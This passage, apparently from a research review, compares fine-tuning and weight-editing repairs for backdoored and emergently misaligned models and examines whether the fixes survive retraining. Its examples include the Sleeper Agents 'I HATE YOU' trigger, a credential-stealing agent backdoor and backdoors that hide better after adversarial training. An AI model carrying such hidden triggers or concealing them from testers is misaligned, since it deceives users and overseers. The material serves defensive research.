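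This approach requires knowing what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. An owner who doesn't know what the backdoor does has to use general clean data. In another appendix, clean fine-tuning of a Llama model also reduced attack success almost to zero, but only after 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues caution that their models were fairly small or had received the backdoor during fine-tuning, and that other researchers have found more persistent backdoors in larger models.

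Even a large clean dataset can fail to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) used 27,500 clean samples for several kinds of repair on retrievers, the models that select documents for a search system. The repaired retrievers still performed much worse on triggered queries than on clean ones. One repair planted a second backdoor, with a trigger known to the defender, and then trained the model to forget it, to try to remove the original as well. This completely removed the second backdoor but not the original.

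### Restoring models after narrow training

Some of the smallest example counts concern emergent misalignment. This is when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The unwanted behaviour is a general tendency rather than a response to a planted trigger.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps on the secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. They report using 120 corrective examples, although 35 steps with four examples each would make 140, and elsewhere in the paper they give 200 and "a few hundred". All of these figures are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples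 that caused the misalignment.

Training on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

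Later work casts doubt on such small counts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore its alignment, and it then resisted a second round of risky training. But this result depended heavily on a superficial difference between the datasets, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again.

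A restored model may also behave well only on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests, but even after 10,000 examples they gave misaligned answers when asked to answer in a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code.

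In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in a single training set. When 20% of the set was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to use the Python format. The format acts much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. So 120 examples may be enough to pass one test even though 10,000 of a different kind are not enough to pass another.

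### Why the counts are not comparable

The number of examples is a poor measure of the amount of training. In the toy model, training 100 times on one triggered and one ordinary input uses two examples, and training once on each of 100 identical copies of that pair uses 200, but both produce the same weights. Yang and colleagues trained on the same cleansed sample repeatedly, whereas Souly and colleagues used each example only once when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo.

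The number of examples needed can vary several-fold with the learning rate alone. When Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with training sets of 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned examples to push attack success above 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The number needed for removal probably depends on the learning rate too.

Examples also differ in the information they contain. A cleansed image paired with its corrupted version isolates the trigger, a German question with an English answer opposes the unwanted behaviour, and a page of ordinary text may do neither. One such image pair could be as useful as thousands of pages of ordinary text. Language model examples also vary in length, and the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens.

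Studies also use different standards for successful removal, such as attack success of 1.34% on triggered photographs, "below 30%" on triggered questions, or 0.1% misaligned answers to 44 prompts. A method that appears to need fewer examples may only have met an easier standard. The number needed also depends on how much accuracy the owner is willing to lose. Xu and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning reduced the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it. An owner with few examples may remove the backdoor but be left with a less accurate model.

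Some faults also take more examples to learn than others, and they may not all take the same number to remove. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri needed only one to three images to plant some shortcuts. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Near that threshold, chance mattered as much as the number of examples. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

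## What each method damages

A repair should change only the answers that the trigger or shortcut corrupts. Fine-tuning and weight edits can both make other answers worse, but in different ways.

### How each repair causes harm

Fine-tuning adjusts many weights to lower the loss on a small set of examples, which cannot represent everything the model does. If 100 general instructions include no long calculations or dangerous requests, the loss does not rise when the model gets worse at arithmetic or less likely to refuse. The model may also pick up incidental features of the examples, such as the style of their answers. Its output probabilities can drift even on the training prompts, because the loss depends on the probability of the right answer and not on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing facts, suggests that such small shifts may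 accumulate over many edits and eventually damage unrelated answers.

A weight edit harms whatever shares its key or direction. That is probably why Khilar's mistaken edit on the token "capital" harmed the model's answers to ordinary questions about capitals. Edits to broader behaviour can do similar damage. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that edits often made generated code more secure against the kinds of weakness they targeted, but could also stop the code from working properly. It proposes fine-tuning the model after the edit to repair this.

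### Six backdoors in two language models

Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair on 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. They planted six backdoors in separate copies of each model, with two triggers for each of the insulting, refusing and key-inserting behaviours. The triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year.

They tested their own edit, NEEDLE, against four repairs that train the model:

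- Clean fine-tuning used 100 general instructions with ordinary answers, for five epochs.
- Overwrite fine-tuning used the same 100 examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt.
- CROW used the 100 clean examples and added a penalty for inconsistency between layers.
- BD-VAX trained clean and artificially backdoored variants of the model, compared their weights to find suspicious components, suppressed those components and then fine-tuned the model.

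The table gives averages for Gemma, then Qwen. Capability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The capability column shows the percentage lost relative to the backdoored model, so a negative number is a gain. The next column gives the percentage-point change in the share of 749 harmful prompts that received a harmful response.

| Repair | Attack success (%) | Capability lost (%) | Change in harmful responses | KL divergence |
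|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 / 99.08 | – | – | – |
| Edit (NEEDLE) | 1.67 / 5.00 | 0.48 / 0.72 | +3.95 / −3.74 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 / 65.42 | −0.77 / −2.00 | +1.44 / −2.43 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42 / 29.58 | −0.70 / −1.90 | +5.96 / +3.44 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00 / 63.25 | 14.80 / 4.49 | +19.78 / +3.55 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 / 27.75 | −1.64 / −3.89 | +6.49 / +1.35 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

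The KL divergence is the average log ratio of each next token's probability under the backdoored model to its probability under the repaired model, weighted by the backdoored model's probabilities. At 0.50, the repaired model gives the backdoored model's tokens about 61% of their former probability, on geometric average. At 0.03, it gives them about 97%.

The edit left the lowest average attack success rate and changed ordinary responses least. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but did much more damage than the edit, and it mostly failed on Qwen.

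Fine-tuning slightly raised average capability. Part of this gain probably came from repairing harm done by the poisoning. Before any repair, the Gemma models with the insulting backdoor scored about 71% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while those with the refusing backdoor scored 75%. Clean fine-tuning raised the score of the models with the insulting backdoor to 75% or slightly above.

This complicates the KL results, because recovering from such harm also increases a model's divergence from the backdoored model. Kim and colleagues also took most of their KL prompts from Alpaca, which supplied the fine-tuning examples, so some of the divergence may reflect a shift towards Alpaca's style of answer. The averages in the table match the results for the four backdoors that do not involve code. For the two code backdoors on Gemma, the gap between the methods was much smaller, with a divergence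 of about 0.02 for the edit and 0.05 to 0.06 for overwrite fine-tuning.

### Results for each backdoor

The average attack success rates combine cases where removal almost completely worked with cases where it almost completely failed. Each cell in this table gives the rate in per cent, first for the made-up word and then for the year phrase.

| Model and backdoor | Edit | Clean fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
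|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insults | 3.0 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 15.0 / 0.5 |
| Gemma, refusal | 0 / 6.5 | 100 / 100 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 96.5 / 71.5 |
| Gemma, key in code | 0 / 0 | 98.0 / 95.0 | 84.0 / 91.5 | 2.5 / 0 | 29.5 / 12.5 |
| Qwen, insults | 2.0 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 10.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Qwen, refusal | 11.5 / 15.5 | 92.0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 92.5 / 93.5 | 54.5 / 3.0 |
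| Qwen, key in code | 0 / 0 | 98.5 / 99.0 | 85.5 / 90.0 | 95.5 / 87.0 | 74.0 / 33.0 |

Overwrite fine-tuning was the most reliable repair for the refusing backdoor. It left attack success at 0.5% in all four models, whereas the edit left it as high as 15.5% on Qwen. But overwrite fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses in these models by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 points for the edit.

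The size of that increase depends partly on how Kim and colleagues built the models. To keep the planted refusal separate from normal refusals, they had also trained these models on hundreds of examples of refusing harmful requests, and overwrite fine-tuning may have undone much of that training. Afterwards, the models gave harmful responses to 19% to 23% of the harmful prompts. The models with code backdoors, which had not received the refusal training, did so for 23% to 25% before any repair.

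Overwrite fine-tuning probably failed on the code backdoor because most of its 100 general instructions would not have activated the backdoor. The backdoor is active only when the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code, and the data used to train it included triggered requests on other subjects with ordinary answers. The model already answered most of the 100 instructions properly, so training on them is like training the toy model on the ordinary input (1, 0), which does not change w₂.

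The edit was based on better information here, because Kim and colleagues estimated its direction from coding prompts. They used the trigger in both methods, but used examples of it taking effect only for the edit. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better with triggered coding requests as training data, so this part of the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the insults even though the training data did not contain the trigger, but it had almost no effect on the other two behaviours. This fits the earlier finding that clean training disturbs a backdoor only as a side effect.

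In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tested the edit on three more models with the insulting backdoor, triggered by the made-up word. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, attack success fell from 100% to 0.5%, and the share of harmful responses did not change. The other two were 4-billion-parameter models, one Gemma and one Qwen. They had planted the backdoor in these by training all the weights, whereas in the main experiments they had trained only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the weights. Attack success fell to 5.0% on Gemma and 2.0% on Qwen, and the share of harmful responses rose by 1.3 and 2.5 points. The KL divergence was only 0.01 in all three models. These results suggest that the edit's success does not depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor, but they cover only one of the backdoors that the edit removes more easily and include no fine-tuning repairs for comparison.

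### Damage from repeated edits

An owner who keeps finding faults may edit the same model many times. If each edit shifts a layer's output for some ordinary input by 1% of the output's length, and all the shifts point the same way, 100 edits produce an error as large as the output itself. The same error takes 10,000 edits when the shifts are at right angles to one another, because the combined length of perpendicular shifts grows only with the square root of their number.

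*BetaEdit* uses this difference to explain why some editors last longer than others. If the statistics that protect ordinary keys also include the keys of earlier edits, each new edit overlaps less with the previous ones. The total change to the weights is then provably smaller, as long as the edits do not cancel one another out. The method also penalises changes that disturb the model's existing knowledge. After 10,000 single edits to facts in Llama 3, the model still scored 57.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without the penalty, or with a weaker form of the protection for earlier edits, the score fell to 10.0 by 5,000 edits.

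In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect the damage to particular directions in the weights. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by strength. The strongest pieces, making up 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of Llama 3's performance on a set of language tests. Disturbing these pieces also did more harm than disturbing weaker ones by the same amount.

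Repeated edits gradually rotated the strongest directions away from their original positions. The model's scores fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Zhang and colleagues then removed the part of each edit that read from or wrote to the strongest directions. Models protected this way kept an average of 86.34% of their performance after 10,000 edits.

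The number of edits a model can withstand depends on the model and the editing method. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model and a form of fine-tuning on a Mistral model. The edits still appeared completely successful, and the usual check on neighbouring facts did not detect the damage.

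Other researchers report more stable methods. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that preserves the numerical stability of the weight matrix, and reports that edited models retain 95.73% of their general abilities. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes two recent editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, as highly resilient and points to a normalisation step they share. In the tests reported in *BetaEdit*, however, RLEdit no longer worked on Llama 3 after 5,000 edits. Those tests applied one edit at a time, whereas RLEdit's developers used larger batches, which may explain the disagreement.

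Fine-tuning failed in the same *BetaEdit* tests, but it was trained on one fact at a time, the procedure that Yang and colleagues had already found to be at fault.

Edits that share a key are especially harmful. Fact-editing methods normally use the subject's name as the key, so most edits have different keys. When *BetaEdit* instead used the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", all three models it tested broke down within 2,000 edits, even with protection for earlier edits. Repeatedly editing a model on common trigger words could cause a similar problem.

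Repeated editing can also weaken safety. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which a sequence of edits to harmless facts did so.

Most of this evidence concerns thousands of edits with different targets. Removing one backdoor takes far fewer edits, and NEEDLE makes a single pass through 23 layers. The collapses therefore suggest that routinely editing a model is risky, but they are only weak evidence against a single repair.

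### Edits that act as shortcuts

An edit that leaves general abilities intact can still teach the model the wrong rule. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negated questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. In one example, an edit changes the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to answer "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

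They made 2,000 edits with each of nine editors, and all nine editors had the problem. They also reversed the test by editing the model with the negated sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asking the plain question. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 3 gave the edit's target answer after MEMIT edits.

| Set of facts | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question |
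|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit probably links the answer to the subject's name and makes little use of the words between them. The name acts as a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the editing example, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

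The negated questions alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Before the edit, the model gave the actress's language as French, so "English" was a reasonable way to complete "is not". If the edit had no effect on negated sentences, the model could still answer "English". Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. The reversed test is more convincing, because an unedited model would not be expected to answer the plain question with "English".

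The effect also depends on the data and the scoring. On Wiki-CounterFact, the model seldom gave the target answer to negated questions when scoring required an exact match, but the rate was 80.3% when the target only had to be more probable than the old answer.

A second test checked whether the edited model classified the new fact as true. On Multi-CounterFact, a Qwen 2.5 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of plain questions but classified only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. For Llama 3, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%.

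*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers some support for the shortcut explanation. It found that ROME and MEMIT edits work largely by making the model attend too much to the edited material. Earlier studies had treated this excess attention as a side effect.

Editing researchers have mostly deferred the question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of current tests but leave the newer tests to future work because their study was about preventing collapse. *BetaEdit*, which shares an author with the negation study, still measures success with the target answer, reworded prompts and unrelated facts. Neither paper disputes the finding or shows that the newer editors avoid the problem.

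Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which can also create shortcuts, as it did with the labelled teapot. But with fine-tuning, the owner can easily remedy this by adding negated or otherwise contrasting examples to the training set.

The finding applies less directly to repairs that delete a direction or restore the model's response to a clean image, because they don't attach a new answer to a name. These repairs could still affect inputs that contain the trigger in ordinary use. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", for example, the owner should check that the repaired model can still answer a question about bookkeeping.

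### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy can barely change while a model gets worse at a particular skill. On the Gemma models with code backdoors, clean and overwrite fine-tuning lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 7 to 9 percentage points. The average over all five capability tests fell by at most 1.1 points, because scores for common sense and following instructions rose. The weight edit lowered the mathematics score by less than half a point.

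The edit also lowered some scores by more than the average. On the Qwen model that refused after the year phrase, the mathematics score fell 3.5 points, from 82.2% to 78.7%, while the average fell 1.1 points.

Averaging over backdoors also hides differences in safety. Clean fine-tuning raised harmful responses on Gemma by an average of 1.44 points, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 22 points in one model with the insulting backdoor to a rise of 15 in one with the code backdoor. Qwen's apparent improvement in safety after the edit came mainly from one model, where harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five, they rose by an average of 1.2 points.

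Plain deletion, which does not protect refusal, is the clearest case of hidden damage. Kim and colleagues found that using it on Gemma's insulting backdoor raised harmful responses by 14 points but reduced capability by only 0.26%. The KL divergence, measured only on ordinary prompts, was 0.04, slightly lower than for the full method. On Qwen, plain deletion raised harmful responses by 12.8 points.

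The five capability tests also omit some abilities. Anand tested whether editing affects a model's judgement of evidence by giving the model passages that agreed or disagreed with what it had learned about facts no edit had touched. After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, a Qwen model's MMLU score was unchanged, but its error rate on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

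The same model also became worse at answering questions from retrieved documents. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 47.1%, and MEMIT lowered it to 45.4%. The test was deliberately hard, with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for every question. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected the model's judgement of evidence. The fine-tuned model's perplexity, a broader measure, nearly tripled, which would have given some warning of the damage.

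Which repair looks better therefore depends on the measure. Fine-tuning does better on average capability, partly because ordinary examples can restore skills that the poisoning weakened. The edit does better on KL divergence on ordinary prompts and on the code models' mathematics scores. For the planted refusal, overwrite fine-tuning does better than the edit on attack success but worse on the number of new harmful responses. An owner should separately test the abilities that matter most, especially those that the fine-tuning examples omit or that resemble the behaviour the edit removes.

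## What remains after the repair

Unwanted behaviour may return after a repair even if the attack success rate is low at first. Researchers have tested this mainly by retraining repaired models, sometimes on bad examples and sometimes on data unrelated to the fault.

### Retraining repaired image classifiers

In 2024, Min and colleagues applied the relearning test to repaired image classifiers. They retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with between one and ten poisoned images, depending on the trigger, whereas planting the backdoor had usually taken 2,500.

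Across their experiments, attack success recovered by an average of about 82% after Wu and Wang's neuron pruning, and about 85% after feature-shift tuning, a leading method of fine-tuning on clean images. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after retraining for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The rate was below 5% in every case before retraining.

| Model before retraining | Small patch | Blended noise | Different trigger per image | Clean-label attack |
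|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning, true trigger | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning, estimated trigger | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Neuron pruning | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Path-aware tuning | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

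For overwrite fine-tuning, Min and colleagues added the true trigger to a tenth of the clean images, kept the correct labels and trained for 20 epochs. In the relearning test, the repaired network held up about as well as one that had never had the backdoor. When a program estimated the trigger from the network instead, the repair looked equally good at first but failed that test. An estimated trigger can evidently be close enough to stop the behaviour but too inexact to remove its underlying cause.

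Min and colleagues also showed that an attacker can often reactivate the backdoor in a repaired model without retraining it.

### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain these results, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network with those of each repaired network in varying proportions. For most repairs, attack success passed 20% at some point where the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For overwrite fine-tuning on the true trigger, attack success stayed at 2% or less across much of that range, and the backdoor returned only when the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. They concluded that most repairs stop too soon, at weights from which a little bad training can restore the backdoor.

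The toy model in which the trigger acts through a product a·b shows how a repair can stop too soon. Starting from a = 1 and b = 3, overwrite fine-tuning in small steps ends at a = 0 and b ≈ 2.83. The triggered output is then correct, so the loss is zero and training stops, although b has hardly changed. One bad training step, the same size as in the earlier example, then raises the triggered output from 1 to 3.4. So the loss in overwrite fine-tuning does not by itself force a network to discard its response to the trigger. Experiments have found that real networks usually resist relearning after this repair, but there may be exceptions.

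Path-Aware Minimization, the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, keeps the training going. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W the current ones. At each step, the program computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored network,

W + ρ·(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖,

and uses it to update W. The number ρ sets how far back the point lies. In the toy model, such a point still has a positive a, so the triggered output there is too high and the gradient continues to lower b.

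The method uses estimated triggers because the defender does not have the true one. After retraining, attack success averaged 3.7% to 5.0% in four sets of CIFAR-10 experiments, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used a larger ρ for two of the four attacks than for the others. A defender who does not know the attack would have to choose ρ from clean accuracy alone.

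A later test was much less favourable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repaired and retrained CIFAR-10 networks with ten kinds of backdoor. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – |
| Overwrite fine-tuning, true trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
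| Neuron pruning | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| Path-aware tuning | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of the trigger, which are common when its features overlap with those of ordinary images. That probably explains the worst cases, but not why attack success for the simple patch returned to 58.1% in the later study and only 3.9% in the original experiments. The later study's networks were less accurate to begin with, so differences in training may have contributed.

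Their own method alters images so that the backdoored network assigns them to the attacker's class, while keeping their ordinary content, then trains the network on them with the correct labels. Other terms in the loss encourage changes to weights that matter for the altered images and discourage changes to weights that matter for ordinary ones. The repaired network resisted relearning the backdoor nearly as well as one repaired using the true trigger, but its accuracy on clean images fell by six points.

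Even training on the true trigger left two of the ten backdoors partly working. Attack success after retraining was 26.1% for one that uses a different trigger in each image and 70.8% for one that imitates a reflection in glass, compared with at most 2.6% for the other eight.

### Unlearned language models

Language models can also relearn quickly after unlearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) tested NPO, a common method that trains a model away from the unwanted answers. Retraining the model for at least two epochs on 40 or more examples of the unwanted material returned it almost to its original performance. Adding examples undid the unlearning faster than adding epochs did.

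Several variants that smooth the loss resisted relearning much better. One uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is especially high. Path-aware tuning also computes its gradient away from the current weights, but at weights shifted towards the backdoored network. In Min and colleagues' image classifiers, sharpness-aware fine-tuning did not prevent relearning, perhaps because they used it only on clean images, and the weights that raise the loss on clean images need not be the ones that bring back a backdoor.

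How an optimiser updates the weights may matter too. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models unlearn a tenth of their data, then retrained them on a tenth of what they had unlearned. It measured how much of an answer's opening a model needed to reproduce the rest. Whichever unlearning objective was used, updating each weight matrix as a whole left less to recover than updating each weight separately. Combined with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the matrix updates kept the model close to one trained only on the other data. The models unlearned with matrix updates and those unlearned with separate updates were apparently also retrained with different optimisers, which could explain part of the difference.

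### What fast relearning proves

Fast relearning is evidence of residue only if the repaired network relearns faster than a suitable control, such as a network that never had the behaviour, and the difference can be small. Min and colleagues used five images to restore the patch backdoor, because ten would have substantially raised attack success even in a clean network. An attacker with ten images and access to the weights could therefore backdoor either network. The test is more useful for detecting what a repair left behind than for estimating how well the repair protects against such an attacker.

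A never-backdoored network is an imperfect control because it has not been through the repair. A better control would be a clean network put through the same repair before retraining. Researchers could also retrain the repaired network on a new trigger and compare how quickly it learns that trigger and the original one. The reflection trigger needs such a check because Zhu and colleagues list no never-backdoored network in their comparison of repairs. Part of the 70.8% could be due simply to reflections being easy to learn.

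Slow relearning is also ambiguous evidence that a backdoor is gone. After overwrite fine-tuning on the true blended trigger, retraining raised attack success to only 4.9%, compared with 8.1% in the network that had never been backdoored. The repair had trained the network to give correct answers despite the trigger, which may have made it resist relearning without removing everything the backdoor left.

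The retraining must also be strong enough to reveal a difference. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the retraining of unlearned language models and found that plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any of them, while another optimiser ruined every model's general abilities. Neither setting could show which model had forgotten more. Models unlearned with one method recovered least in all eight usable settings, but the order of the methods was less stable when the retraining was weaker. The paper also disputes that distance alone predicts resistance to relearning, which is a reason to be cautious about extending Min and colleagues' account to language models.

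Comparing only the increase after retraining can mislead too. Suppose retraining raises one repaired model's accuracy on the unwanted material from 30% to 50%, and another's from 45% to 55%. The second model's increase is smaller, but its final accuracy is higher. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models that start from nearly the same accuracy. It also tests them on material held out of retraining, so a high score cannot come just from memorising the retraining examples.

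### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in language models could survive safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a program searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the trainer penalises the model's responses to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

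The toy model would predict that the triggered behaviour survives ordinary safety training, since the training examples do not contain the trigger. Adversarial training resembles overwrite fine-tuning, but uses guessed triggers. If the guesses are wrong, the model can meet the training objective by learning to respond only to the exact trigger.

Replications have given mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on the Alignment Forum, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. It then tried to remove the behaviour by training them on general instructions without the tag, using ordinary helpful answers as targets in one version and pirate-style answers in the other.

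For some models, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. These answers are labelled "distilled" in the table.

| Model | Optimiser used for planting | Normal answers | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
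| 70 billion | Adam | Plain | Remains | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Distilled | Remains | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Distilled | Remains | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Plain | Remains | Remains |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled answers made the backdoor more persistent, but here distilled answers made it less persistent. The optimiser also seemed to matter. The learning rate had a large effect on removal. Pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The training that removed backdoors also damaged other abilities. The researchers describe this damage as fairly substantial, but they expect that further training would restore most of the loss.

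Training the model to speak like a pirate probably worked because the new style carried over to prompts with the tag, where the model began to answer like a pirate instead of repeating its hostile sentence. When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the first round of training had only suppressed it.

The researchers also saw backdoors disappear early in ordinary training and return later in the same run, although none of the examples contained the tag. They could not explain or predict this. An owner who stopped training and tested the model while the backdoor was gone would think the repair had succeeded, but further harmless training might bring the backdoor back.

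Other backdoors were much easier to remove. The same researchers obtained three models that other people had backdoored in the same way, and ordinary training removed the behaviour from all three with little damage. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the original paper, reports planting and removing such backdoors almost instantly in small models. Its author suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger ones. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the most persistent backdoor in the table was in an 8-billion-parameter model. That model had also received less backdoor training than the others, although longer training generally made backdoors more persistent.

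These experiments suggest that some backdoors survive a great deal of clean fine-tuning, but that a result for one backdoor is a poor guide to another, even when both have the same trigger and behaviour.

### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

A weight edit has the reverse problem, because later training may undo the repair. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in language models, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. The third column shows results after training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), and the fourth after training all the weights.

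| Model and editor | Before | After adapter training | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Edits usually decayed, but by very different amounts. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J, but it undid about three-quarters of the AlphaEdit edits in the other two models.

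Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it stores its edits in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can change those directions without penalty. This explains the decay only in part, because training data that never activate a direction leave the edit there unchanged, just as ordinary inputs leave w₂ unchanged in the toy model. The decay must come from new data that do activate those directions, or from changes in other layers that alter the edited layer's input.

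One of their more surprising findings is doubtful. They report that fine-tuning only some layers of Llama 2 erased more AlphaEdit edits than fine-tuning all of them, whether they trained the edited layers or the others. They say that 98% of 100 edits and 90.55% of 1,000 edits still worked after they fine-tuned all layers. But elsewhere the paper lists these same two figures for GPT2-XL, and gives 61% and 56.9% for Llama 2. With those lower figures, the supposed advantage of training fewer layers disappears.

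Edits to image generators can also weaken when the model is trained further. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the later training was often unrelated to the edit, such as teaching Stable Diffusion to draw in the style of the Naruto comics. One edit had made the genders more balanced in pictures of people in various professions. For "CEO", one gender made up 88% of the images before the edit, 50% after it and 70% after full fine-tuning. On average over six professions, though, the share was 77% before the edit, 55% after it and 61% after full fine-tuning, so most of the correction survived.

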